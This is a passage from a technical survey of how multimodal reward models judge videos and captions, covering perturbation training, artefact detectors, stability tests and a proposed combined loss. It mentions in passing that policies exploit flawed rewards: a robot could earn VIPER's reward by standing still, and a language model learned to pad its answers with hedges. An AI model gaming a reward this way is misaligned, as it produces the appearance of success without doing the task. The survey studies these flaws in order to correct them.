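| Average | 73.3 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 96.4 |

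VideoReward, a judge trained on human preferences, has the best average. It also leads on shuffled and held frames, the two changes that reuse the original's frames, although the best reward model does worst on these two. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, general models prompted to act as judges, also do poorly on shuffled frames, so training on preferences is not the only cause of poor results there.

Part of the gap on held frames may come from how judges sample a video. The clips have 81 frames, and several judges receive only eight. When the altered clip contains 8 to 12 different pictures, a judge that samples eight frames may never receive the same picture twice. VideoReward's accuracy on held frames rose to 82.3% when it was given more frames, and GPT-4.1 scored 18.9 points higher at its best setting than with four frames.

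Using more frames helped little on shuffled clips. VideoReward reached 66.1%, but GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B each lost more than six points. The comparison with people is somewhat unfair here, because people watch the whole clip and probably notice a jump wherever two segments meet, while a judge with eight or ten frames has to work out the order from the content.

Some of the lowest scores are also too low because *IsoVRBench* counts ties as wrong answers. The judge LiFT uses so few distinct scores that it tied on 61% of pairs. Excluding ties raises its average from 19.5% to 50.7% and moves VisionReward from seventh to second place among the nine.

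Judges' results on older benchmarks did not predict which of them would detect shuffled frames. Across five published benchmarks, the rank correlation between benchmark results and accuracy on shuffled frames ranged from −0.15 to 0.37, and none of the correlations differed reliably from zero. On three benchmarks of human preferences, a rule based only on which generators made the two videos predicts 74% to 78% of the labels. VideoReward does worse than this rule on all three. A judge can therefore do well on such a benchmark by recognising generators, much as a judge of answers can do well by preferring the more informative text.

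#### Training on the same eight changes

The benchmark paper also presents two judges trained on 160,000 pairs built in the same way, with 20,000 for each type of change and no human labels. IsoVRM-Q2 started from the general model Qwen2-VL-2B, and IsoVRM-VR started from VideoReward, which had already been trained on human preferences.

Both averaged higher than VideoReward on the benchmark, by 23.0 and 23.4 points. They reached 84.9% and 89.5% on shuffled frames, and at least 99% on six of the eight changes. The prompts were new, but the eight changes were the same as in training, so this was a test on new scenes only, as the paper acknowledges.

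One of those six changes cuts generation from 50 steps to 8, and people agreed with its label only 84% of the time. The trained judges therefore pick up differences that people miss or don't mind. These could be real flaws too subtle for most viewers, or traces of the shorter generation that have nothing to do with quality. The benchmark's 16-step set would help distinguish the two. Eight of the nine existing reward models did 7 to 14 points worse on it than on the 8-step set. If the trained judges' accuracy collapsed at 16 steps, they would have learned traces specific to the 8-step setting.

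Benchmarks with human labels give a more sober picture. The table shows accuracy in percent, without ties.

| Benchmark | Pairs | VideoReward | IsoVRM-Q2 | IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 20,997 | 73.2 | 71.5 | 73.3 |
| GenAI-Bench | 1,270 | 69.9 | 67.9 | 68.2 |
| VBench-2.0 | 11,029 | 56.3 | 60.1 | 63.5 |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 116 | 66.4 | 61.2 | 69.0 |

The judge trained without human labels beats VideoReward on one benchmark and trails it on three, though 116 pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion. Coming this close without human labels is useful in practice. However, the gain was 23 points on the changes used in training but ranged from −5 to +4 points on videos that differ naturally.

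The team then used the judges as reward models to train a video generator. In comparisons on 80 prompts, people preferred the IsoVRM-Q2 generator to the one trained with VideoReward 56.2% of the time. That is less than two standard errors above an even split, even if all 240 decisions were independent. IsoVRM-VR had learned to detect shuffled frames, but the generator trained with it scored 13.8% on a test of motion order, down from 19.9% before training. With 181 videos, the drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign of improvement. Generators rarely play six segments in the wrong order, so a judge that detects this may not help with the mistakes they do make.

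### Planted caption errors and real ones

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained a judge on planted errors and tested it on real ones. They left a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, unchanged and added a very small scoring layer. For each answer, they average the model's internal activations over the answer's tokens at one intermediate layer. Call this average $\bar{h}$. The score is

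$$s = w^{\top}\bar{h},$$

where the weights $w$ are the only part that learns. The smallest version has 2,048 of them.

The training data consists of image captions and altered copies of them. If a caption mentions two brown horses beside a red fence, the copy might mention a blue fence. A simple program makes the edits, so no person or model has to write or label the copies. For half of the copies in the smaller of the two training sets, the program changes a single colour, number, size or position word. For the rest, it changes every such word, attaches the end of another caption, shuffles and drops sentences, or substitutes the caption of a different image. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss to push the original caption's score above the altered one's.

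The table shows percent accuracy on VL-RewardBench before and after training. Other models wrote the answers in the benchmark's pairs, so the errors are ones that models actually made.

| Model | All pairs | Hallucination | Reasoning | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.9 → 66.9 | 59.8 → 76.2 | 52.7 → 58.7 | 52.5 → 42.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.5 → 68.0 | 52.2 → 77.4 | 56.8 → 60.6 | 46.4 → 42.0 |
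| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 → 68.2 | 55.4 → 76.5 | 56.1 → 63.1 | 45.9 → 42.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 57.0 → 60.2 | 61.6 → 67.8 | 54.6 → 56.8 | 42.5 → 34.8 |

The gains are largest on hallucination, where one answer describes something that is not in the image. This is the best evidence from the studies considered here that a judge can learn to catch real errors by training on planted ones. But accuracy on general questions fell for all four models.

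The untrained judge in the table is a weak baseline, however, because it just picks the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. Prompting the model to compare the answers works better, and the trained scoring layer did not beat prompting on another benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench 2. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 64.6% there when prompted as a judge and 59.9% with the trained layer. The trained layer does take less compute to run.

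The scoring layer can also learn a preference for longer or shorter responses. On the safety questions of the original Multimodal RewardBench, the 2B judge scored 99.8% and the 8B judge 18.7%. Li and colleagues attribute both figures to a length preference that reverses between the two models. Running the judges without images would show how much of the gain on hallucination comes from the text.

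#### Comparison with AI-feedback data

Li and colleagues also trained the 2B scoring layer on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset of model-written answers that another model ranked. Some of RLAIF-V's images and questions also appear in VL-RewardBench. On the 921 VL-RewardBench pairs that don't overlap with RLAIF-V, the judge trained on single-word caption edits scored 74.7% and the one trained on RLAIF-V scored 67.2%.

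Training on the machine-made errors thus gave clearly better results, but it also used more text. The captions are longer than the RLAIF-V answers, so 15,000 pairs contained 6.4 million tokens instead of 2.6 million. The result also depends on training so few weights. When the team trained the whole model on the RLAIF-V pairs, it reached 72.7% on the same 921 pairs, which is too close to 74.7% to tell which is better.

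For accuracy on real answers, the type of edit mattered much more than how well the judge learned it. A judge trained only to reject captions of other images got 99% of such pairs right, yet scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, no better than the untrained model's 56.3%. Changing more words per caption raised the judge's accuracy on the kind of pair it was trained on from 82% with one edit to 99.6% with about 14, but its accuracy on VL-RewardBench barely changed, from 70.9% to 70.7%. A developer who tests only on the kind of pair used in training would pick the wrong judge in both comparisons.

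#### Choosing among a model's own captions

Choosing the best of one model's outputs is harder than comparing answers from a benchmark. Li and colleagues had two models write 16 captions for each image and let the 8B judge choose. Across the two captioning models and two sets of 500 images, 38% to 41% of the chosen captions mentioned an object that isn't in the image. When each model instead wrote a single caption by always taking the most probable next word, the rate was 35% to 40%, so the judge's choices were no improvement. Perfect choices would have lowered the rate to between 6% and 9%.

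Yet the same judges scored one of these captions above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time. Some of the errors came from a language model rather than the editing program. Telling a caption from a copy with an added error is evidently a different skill from finding the most truthful of 16 different captions.

Training on the captioning models' own mistakes did help. An automatic check labeled the models' outputs, and a scoring layer trained on 3,462 pairs of them chose captions with an error rate 5.1 points below that of the single most probable caption. On images left out of training, the rate was still 4.1 points lower. The same check measured these error rates, so the judge may have learned what the check looks for rather than truthfulness in general. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was also lower, at 61.5% compared with 67.9% for the judge trained on planted errors. A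 developer who knows which model the judge will score should include that model's errors in training and keep some of them for testing.

### Indirect evidence from models that answer questions

Two studies trained models on some perturbations and tested them on others. The models answered questions about videos, so the results apply to judges only by analogy.

#### Two mask styles in training, four in testing

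He, Boo and Yoon (2026), in *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?*, trained models to cope with damaged video. Their method, ROVA, shuffles the frames and adds one of four styles of mask, which imitate weather, poor lighting, camera shake, or objects that block the view. The model answers from the clean video and from the damaged one. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}} + \alpha_r\,\text{Sim}_{\text{reasoning}} + \alpha_a\,\text{Sim}_{\text{answer}},$$

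where the last two terms measure how closely its reasoning and its answer on the damaged video match those on the clean one. GPT-4o rates the match.

In one experiment, the judge was trained on only two styles and tested on all four. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-VL-13B. An asterisk marks a style that was not in training. The last row is for a model trained on random masks of a fixed shape.

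| Styles in training | Weather | Blocked view | Camera shake | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, blocked view | 54.2 | 50.4 | 52.9* | 53.6* |
| Weather, camera shake | 53.9 | 52.5* | 53.3 | 52.8* |
| Blocked view, lighting | 53.2* | 50.2 | 52.5* | 54.9 |
| Random masks | 46.9 | 43.2 | 45.4 | 47.1 |

This comes close to the leave-one-out design, and nearly all of the gain carried over to perturbations left out of training. For camera shake, the model that had not trained on it scored 52.9%, compared with 53.3% for one that had and 45.4% for the one trained on random masks. For a blocked view, the model that had not trained on it did best.

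However, the four styles are similar. Each multiplies the pixels by a map that dims or hides parts of the picture, so learning to handle one style should help the judge with the others.

For a judge, the larger problem is that ROVA rewards stability, not sensitivity, because the model is rewarded for giving the same answer on both versions. A model that ignored the video would get full reward on those two terms, and only the reward for correct answers works against this. Because the damage includes shuffled frames, the method also rewards unchanged answers to questions about order, which is the opposite of what a contrastive bonus should teach. He and colleagues provide good evidence that tolerance of damage carries over to similar damage, but they did not test whether a model that learns to notice one changed fact will notice another.

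#### One perturbation per training run

Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Without Engagement*, reward sensitivity directly. (This is a different team from Liang, Ou and colleagues, who weighted tokens by KL divergence.) Their models are given a video and a list of events, and must pick the events that caused the final one. Most models they tested made little use of the video, and 15 of the 17 identified the causes at least as well when every clip was blank.

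Their training method adds a term to the GRPO objective:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid V)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{V})\big).$$

Here $V$ is the intact video, $\tilde{V}$ is the perturbed one, and $\pi$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token at each position in an answer it has already written. The term is not part of the reward, so it can't cancel within a group.

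Each run used a single perturbation: shuffling some of the frames, masking a region in each frame, or replacing some frames with blank ones. None of the runs trained on the three changes used for testing:

- For fake events, the list includes invented causes that sound likely. The table shows how often the model switched to them after answering correctly without them, so lower is better.
- For fake video, generated clips replace the footage of the causes. They depict the same events in scenes that don't match the rest of the video, and the right answer is "none of them".
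- For blank video, every clip is white, and the right answer is again "none of them".

The results are for Qwen3-VL-8B, in percent.

| Training | Causes found, intact video | Switched to fake events | Correct on fake video | Correct on blank video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 24.6 |
| Plain GRPO | 41.3 | 52.1 | 10.0 | 20.8 |
| With shuffled frames | 43.1 | 42.2 | 17.2 | 32.0 |
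| With masked regions | 41.9 | 46.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| With blank frames | 41.4 | 45.5 | 14.4 | 27.0 |

Unlike most others, this study includes plain GRPO, without perturbations, as a control. Plain GRPO found more causes in intact videos but did worse than the untrained model on all three tests. Every version with a perturbation did better than plain GRPO on all three.

Training with shuffled frames gave the best results on every test, including the one with blank video. That test is almost a stronger version of the perturbation used in training with blank frames, yet training with shuffled frames scored five points higher on it. With about 500 videos per test, a five-point difference could be chance, but the 11.2-point gain over plain GRPO is unlikely to be. Liang and colleagues suggest that shuffling helps because it breaks the order of cause and effect. If so, the ranking may not hold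 for a judge that scores answers about videos of rooms where nothing moves.

Some of the gains on fake and blank video may come from the model choosing "none of them" more often, without paying more attention to what the video shows. That habit doesn't help on the test with fake events, yet the shuffled-frame run still cut the switching rate on that test by almost ten points. The improvement is therefore probably real, but it is small in absolute terms, since the best model was still wrong on 83% of the fake videos.

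On four general benchmarks, which use intact videos of new scenes, the trained model scored 1.3 to 2.9 points above one trained with plain GRPO. The method therefore did not hurt ordinary video understanding.

### The missing test on a judge

The table sorts the four studies by what they tested after training.

| Study | Model trained | New scenes | New strengths | New kinds | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
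| *IsoVRBench* | Judge of generated videos | Yes, large gains | Test set exists | No | Human preferences, mixed results |
| Li and colleagues | Judge of answers and captions | Yes | Varied in training only | Errors written by a language model | Better on benchmark pairs, not at choosing captions |
| He and colleagues | Answering model | Yes | Not separately | Yes, among similar masks | Not a judge |
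| Liang and colleagues | Answering model | Yes | Blank frames to blank video | Yes, modest gains | Not a judge |

Shekhar et al. and Park et al. also tested their judges on outside benchmarks with human labels, so their evaluations come closest to a test on real errors.

None of these studies trains a judge on some perturbations and then measures its sensitivity to one left out of training. *IsoVRBench* comes close. It reports that training IsoVRM-Q2 without the three changes that swap in a weaker generator lowered accuracy on three human-labeled benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.9 points, but it does not report how the resulting judge performed on the omitted generator swaps.

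That evaluation would test a judge on a whole family of changes left out of its training, and the scores to compare it with already exist. VideoReward has the same architecture and learned from human preferences alone, so it can stand in for a judge trained without perturbations. It averages 72.1% on the three generator swaps, while the judges trained on all the perturbations score at least 99%. If the judge that never saw the swaps scored 90%, about two thirds of the gain would have carried over, compared with about a tenth if it scored 75%. Leaving out the two changes that reuse the original video's frames would take one more training run, but it would be more informative for anyone who wants a judge to follow the order of events.

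## Keeping scores steady when a change does not matter

A judge that earns a bonus for changing its score may learn to give lower scores to anything unusual, such as a black patch or broken motion, instead of checking the evidence. VGS guards against this with its harmless-change term, but most of the training rewards described so far lack one.

### Why sensitivity cannot expose an artefact detector

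Suppose a developer has 100 videos of dining rooms where every chair is tucked in, so "Yes, all of them" is the right answer. An editing tool makes two altered copies of each video, one with a chair pulled out and one with the curtains recoloured. The table gives invented counts of how often two judges lower their scores.

| Change | Careful judge: moved | Careful judge: stayed | Artefact detector: moved | Artefact detector: stayed |
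|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair pulled out (truth-changing) | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Curtains recoloured (harmless) | 5 | 95 | 85 | 15 |

The two judges have the same results in the first row, so a contrastive bonus based only on truth-changing edits would reward them equally. Only the second row shows that the detector is reacting to traces of the editing tool.

Testing edits in both directions, as in the leave-one-out protocol, exposes a judge that marks down every edited video, but it doesn't catch every judge that reacts to the edit itself. Another judge might fall back on the text whenever it detects a black patch. If the patch hides the chair, that is the correct response for both right and wrong answers, so the judge would pass in both directions. But it would change its scores in the same way if the patch covered only the curtains, when the scores should stay the same.

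Real videos rarely contain black patches, but they do contain glare, dropped frames and compression blocks. If a judge takes three points off every answer about a dim video, GRPO cancels the deduction when it subtracts the group mean, provided no score reaches the bottom of the scale. The deduction still causes errors when a developer filters data with a fixed threshold. A judge that relies on the text instead of the degraded video is worse for training, because the remaining differences between scores depend on the answers' wording.

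### Verdicts that depend on what happened

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, tested both sides of the problem in simple simulated worlds. (They are a different team from the one behind *VideoRewardBench*.) Their principle is that a verdict should depend on what happened and not on how the evidence is displayed:

$$\hat{Y} \perp \Phi \mid S.$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the verdict, $\Phi$ is the display and $S$ is what happened in the simulation. The formula means that the display does not affect the verdict when the events are the same. A judge that accepts everything satisfies this condition, so Zhang and colleagues also require the judge to accept successful runs and reject failed ones.

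Their benchmark, GridWM-Judge, creates failures in four steps:

1. A planner finds actions that complete a task, such as picking up a key, opening a door and walking to a goal square.
2. The simulator returns to the start and changes one thing, such as the position of the goal.
3. It replays exactly the same actions. The agent still opens the door, but it no longer reaches the goal.
4. It confirms that the first run succeeded and the second failed.

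The simulator draws both runs from scratch, so the failed run has no editing marks that a detector could find. A judge can't tell from the list of actions which run failed, either. But in some worlds the change removes the target object, and a judge could notice that it is missing without following the run.

In one large test, the judges saw a successful example and then accepted or rejected another run. The table gives results in percent for 432 pairs of successful and failed runs. Accuracy is the average of the first two columns.

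| Judge | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs rejected | Accuracy | Both runs in a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 63.7 | 80.5 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0 | 53.0 | 62.5 | 32.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.3 | 93.3 | 52.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the best rejection rate, but only because it rejects nearly everything. GPT-5.4 got both runs right in 32% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random verdicts. It got both wrong in 7% and exactly one right in the other 61%, mostly because it gave both runs the same verdict.

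These rates depend heavily on the prompt. In a separate comparison, asking for a structured verdict raised the share of pairs that Claude got fully right from 22.4% to 54.1%, mainly because Claude accepted far more of the successful runs. The same prompt lowered GPT-5.4's share from 36.7% to 26.5%. Developers should therefore keep the prompt fixed when they measure stability or sensitivity.

Difficulty reading the images also contributes to the models' errors. On 98 pairs, Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with written facts about the simulation, leaving out the outcome. GPT-5.4 then got both runs right in 76.5% of pairs, up from 46.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 92.9%, up from 60.2%. The written facts also made the task easier to understand, so removing the need to read the images may not explain the whole gain.

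#### Changing only the display

To test stability, Zhang and colleagues showed judges the same key frames either as one storyboard or as separate images. For successful runs, the verdict differed between the two formats in 35.7% of 1,620 comparisons across the judges. With separate images, 277 verdicts became correct and 274 became wrong, so these changes nearly cancel out in the average. The prompts and run dates also differed between the formats, so the layout may not have caused all the changes.

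Separate images seemed to help the judges tell success from failure. On average, the ten judges got both runs right in 33.7% of pairs with separate images and 16.3% with storyboards. The difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.063$).

Three smaller display changes had less effect. Adding noise changed whether a verdict was correct in 12.4% of 1,080 comparisons, compared with 9.4% for altering the colours and contrast and 21.1% for reversing the order of the frames. Some of these changes in correctness may be ordinary variation between runs, and none of the 180 tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Reversing the frames is harmless only if the judge is told that they are reversed, because otherwise the reversal can change which answer is correct.

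A judge can also be highly stable but useless, which Zhang and colleagues call a stability trap. In one small test, GPT-5.4 gave the same verdicts in both formats, but it accepted only one of 18 successful runs in each. (Agreement is 66% in another table, which pools successful and failed runs.) The researchers flag any judge that accepts fewer than 10% of successful runs, or that accepts over 90% of successful runs and over 90% of failed ones.

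Good results in the grid worlds did not guarantee good results elsewhere. In 100 pairs from simulated 3D homes, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 97% of the successful runs but rejected only 21% of the failed ones, and it got both right in 20% of pairs. All of these judges were general models without contrastive training, so the experiments don't show whether a contrastive bonus improves or reduces stability.

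### A robot reward tested on both sides

A developer can also try to build stability into a model's internal representation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, did this with DiTaR, which takes a video of a robot at work and a written instruction and gives a reward at each moment. (This team is not the one that trained a judge on planted caption errors.)

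DiTaR learns two compressed codes for each short clip. In the first stage, a decoder has to rebuild the later part of the clip from the earlier part, the first code and the instruction. Because the instruction conveys the task, the first code tends to hold everything else, such as the camera angle and lighting. In the second stage, Li and colleagues freeze the components trained in the first stage and withhold the instruction from the decoder, so a second code has to supply the information about the task.

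A further model learns how the second code normally develops during a task. It receives a noisy copy of the code, the preceding frames and the instruction, and tries to recover the clean code. If its error at time $t$ is $e_t$, the reward is

$$r_t = \exp(-e_t) - \exp(-e_{t-4}).$$

If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.3 over four time steps, the reward is 0.74 − 0.61 = 0.13. The robot gets a positive reward when its behaviour fits the learned task better than it did a moment earlier.

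Li and colleagues then altered videos of expert performances and measured how the reward changed. In the table, the first three alterations disturb the order of events and should lower the reward. The last three affect only the camera or lighting and should not affect the reward, so those rows show only the size of the reward change. All figures are percentages. Of the two earlier reward models, VIPER rewards video to which a prediction model assigns high probability, and ReWiND estimates progress through the task.

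| Change | DiTaR, simulated | VIPER, simulated | ReWiND, simulated | DiTaR, real | VIPER, real | ReWiND, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames shuffled locally | −22.2 | −10.2 | +0.1 | −3.2 | −10.0 | +0.2 |
| Frames shifted by up to two places | −19.1 | −4.7 | +1.5 | −4.2 | −5.5 | +0.6 |
| Chunks shuffled | −28.9 | −9.3 | −15.9 | −7.0 | −11.8 | +19.1 |
| Camera moved | 24.3 | 44.6 | 59.5 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 60.8 |
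| Camera turned 8° | 28.3 | 40.9 | 55.0 | 4.3 | 16.1 | 30.0 |
| Lighting changed heavily | 19.4 | 49.7 | 30.1 | 1.6 | 29.5 | 10.2 |

DiTaR is the steadiest of the three in every row where the reward should not change, but it is steady only relative to the other two. On simulated videos, the changes that should matter lowered its reward by 23% on average, and the harmless ones moved it up or down by an average of 24%. On real videos, the averages were 4.8% and 3.4%. The comparison may be slightly unfair to DiTaR, because rises and falls can cancel out in the first average of each pair, while the second counts only the size of each change.

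It's also debatable whether all three changes to the frame order should lower the reward. Shifting frames by up to two places makes the motion jerky, but the robot still finishes its task. A judge asked only whether the task succeeded should treat the shift as harmless.

#### Shuffled chunks and duplicated frames

VIPER is an example of a reward that passes one test of sensitivity but fails another. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used 16 expert episodes from Bridge, a collection of robot videos, and 16 from a set of real-world videos. The table gives the percentage change in reward.

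| Change | DiTaR, Bridge | VIPER, Bridge | DiTaR, real-world | VIPER, real-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks shuffled | −16.8 | −6.0 | −9.2 | −11.8 |
| Frames duplicated | −21.1 | +7.0 | −26.4 | +5.3 |
| Segment looped | −3.5 | −1.7 | −1.0 | +0.7 |
| Video drifts backward | −2.4 | −0.5 | −1.6 | +0.6 |

VIPER's reward falls when chunks are out of order but rises when frames repeat, probably because a jump between chunks is hard to predict and a repeated frame is very easy. VIPER therefore seems to penalise unpredictable video rather than lack of progress, so a robot trained on it could earn reward by standing still. A developer who tested only shuffled chunks would miss this. With 16 episodes per dataset, the direction of each change is more informative than the exact percentage. DiTaR's reward hardly changes when video is looped or played backward, although a robot that undoes its own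 work should lose reward.

Robots trained with DiTaR on 12 simulated tasks succeeded 94.3% of the time, compared with 65.2% with ReWiND, 39.9% with VIPER and 56.8% with no learned reward. All the robots also received a simple reward for completing the task. DiTaR had learned from a large, varied collection of robot videos, while the other reward models had learned only from expert videos of the test tasks, so its stability may not explain the lead. When Li and colleagues replaced the second code with an ordinary compressed code, success fell to 67.2%. This supports the two-stage design, but they did not report how steady that version's reward was.

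### Different scores for equally good answers

Text-only reward models have a related fault. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good answers. For the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", the reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, though both won Wimbledon titles that year. It gave Jack Sock, who did not win one, −18.8, ranking him above Farah.

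They measure the fault with two rates. Let $u$ be the true quality of an answer, $r$ its score, and $\epsilon$ a gap small enough to ignore:

$$\text{discriminative ability} = \Pr[r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)],$$

$$\text{specificity} = \Pr[\,|r(a) - r(b)| \leq \epsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)].$$

A reward model can rank every better answer above every worse one and still have low specificity. Suppose quality comes in whole steps, and each score contains uniform noise of up to half a step in either direction. The noise can never reverse the order of a better and a worse answer, but specificity is $\epsilon(2 - \epsilon)$, with $\epsilon$ measured in steps. If $\epsilon$ is a tenth of a step, specificity is 0.19, so 81% of equally good pairs get noticeably different scores.

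GRPO can turn such small differences into large updates. If four equally good answers score 8.0, 8.1, 7.9 and 8.0, the standard deviation is about 0.07 and the advantages are 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. Training then reinforces whatever feature raised the score by a tenth of a point, which in a judge of video answers could be a phrase or a patch of glare.

Viswanathan and colleagues propose grouping answers with similar scores and giving every answer in a group the same reward, which is the group's rank. They run the reward model four times with a random 2% of its units switched off to estimate how uncertain each score is. They then calculate the probability that the true scores of two answers lie within a chosen distance of each other, and group answers only if that probability is high enough for every pair in the group. The method needs no retraining and makes GRPO about 15% slower.

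For Skywork V1, they chose a distance of 10 and a minimum probability of 0.8. Hsieh Su-wei, another winner, scored −8.2. If every score had a standard deviation of 2, she and Djokovic would be within 10 points with probability 0.86, so the two could share a reward. Farah would remain below them and would now tie with Sock. Grouping can therefore remove false differences, but it can't correct a wrong score and may erase a real difference.

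The table shows both effects on the part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark with several correct answers per prompt. The figures are percentages, before and after grouping.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 |

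Viswanathan and colleagues also tested how grouping scores affects training. They built a reward model from preference pairs, 80% of which rewarded following instructions and 20% of which rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". A language model trained on the raw scores improved at first, then filled its answers with hedges and followed instructions less well. Training on the grouped scores curbed the hedging.

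With the four existing reward models, grouping improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other 14. In one of those 14, which used Skywork V2, average accuracy on a mathematics test dropped from 51.6% to 33.4% because one of three runs collapsed. All these experiments used text and a single base model, so they don't test whether grouping helps judges of images or video.

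### One objective for both kinds of change

A combined objective should make the score move by the right amount under a truth-changing edit and stay put under a harmless change. As before, $x$, $\tilde{x}$ and $x^{+}$ are the intact, edited and harmlessly changed inputs. Let $s$ be the judge's score, $y$ the correct score for the intact input and $\tilde{y}$ the correct score after the edit. One possible loss, to be made as small as possible, is

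$$\underbrace{(s(x) - y)^2}_{\text{accuracy}} + \lambda_e \underbrace{\big[(s(\tilde{x}) - s(x)) - (\tilde{y} - y)\big]^2}_{\text{truth-changing edit}} + \lambda_h \underbrace{\big(s(x^{+}) - s(x)\big)^2}_{\text{harmless change}},$$

where $\lambda_e$ and $\lambda_h$ set the weight of the last two terms. In the dining room with every chair tucked in, "Yes, all of them" deserves a 10. Pulling a chair out lowers the correct score to 2, and recolouring the curtains leaves it at 10. With both weights set to 1, three judges would do as follows:

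| Judge | Scores: intact, chair out, curtains | Accuracy term | Edit term | Harmless term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9, 3, 9 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Artefact detector | 9, 3, 3 | 1 | 4 | 36 | 41 |
| Ignores the frames | 9, 9, 9 | 1 | 64 | 0 | 65 |

The careful judge differs from the detector only in the harmless term, and from the judge that ignores the frames only in the edit term. If $\lambda_h$ is more than about 1.7 times $\lambda_e$, ignoring the frames gives a lower loss than detecting artefacts. The careful judge still has the lowest loss, but a judge that can't yet see the chair may learn to ignore the frames. Random variation in the scores also adds to the harmless term. If repeated scores for the same input have a standard deviation of 1, that term averages 2 even when the change has no effect.

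With GRPO, the three inputs can be separate training examples, as suggested earlier for swapped clips. The correct scores are 10 for the intact input, 2 for the moved chair and 10 for the recoloured curtains. Under the accuracy reward from *EQA-RM*, the careful judge receives 0.99 on each input, for a total of 2.97. The detector loses reward on the recoloured curtains, and the judge that ignores the frames loses it on the moved chair, so each receives a total of 2.49.

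Researchers have tried parts of this objective separately. In models that answer questions, Liang, Zhu and colleagues rewarded sensitivity and ROVA rewarded stability. For judges, Roy, Leiter and Eger compared the effects of hiding the cited region and hiding a random one. Their comparison requires the two effects to differ, but it doesn't require hiding a random region to have little effect.

The closest precedent for using both terms, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), deals with text. It trains a reward model on pairs of answers that differ mainly in one quality that matters, with the better answer marked. It also uses pairs marked as ties, including pairs in which neither answer addresses the question. If the reward model has learned to favour bullet points, the ties train it not to reward them when the content is irrelevant. None of the studies considered here has trained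 a judge of answers about images or video on such a combined loss, so the formula and its weights are only a proposal.

Anyone who tries this should make each harmless edit with the same tool as the truth-changing edit it is paired with, as when measuring VGS. If a generative model moves the chairs but ordinary compression supplies the harmless edits, the judge can learn to lower its score when it detects traces of the generative model and to ignore compression. It would then satisfy both terms without checking the chairs. The tool should also edit about the same area in both copies, and some of the truth-changing edits should make wrong answers right.
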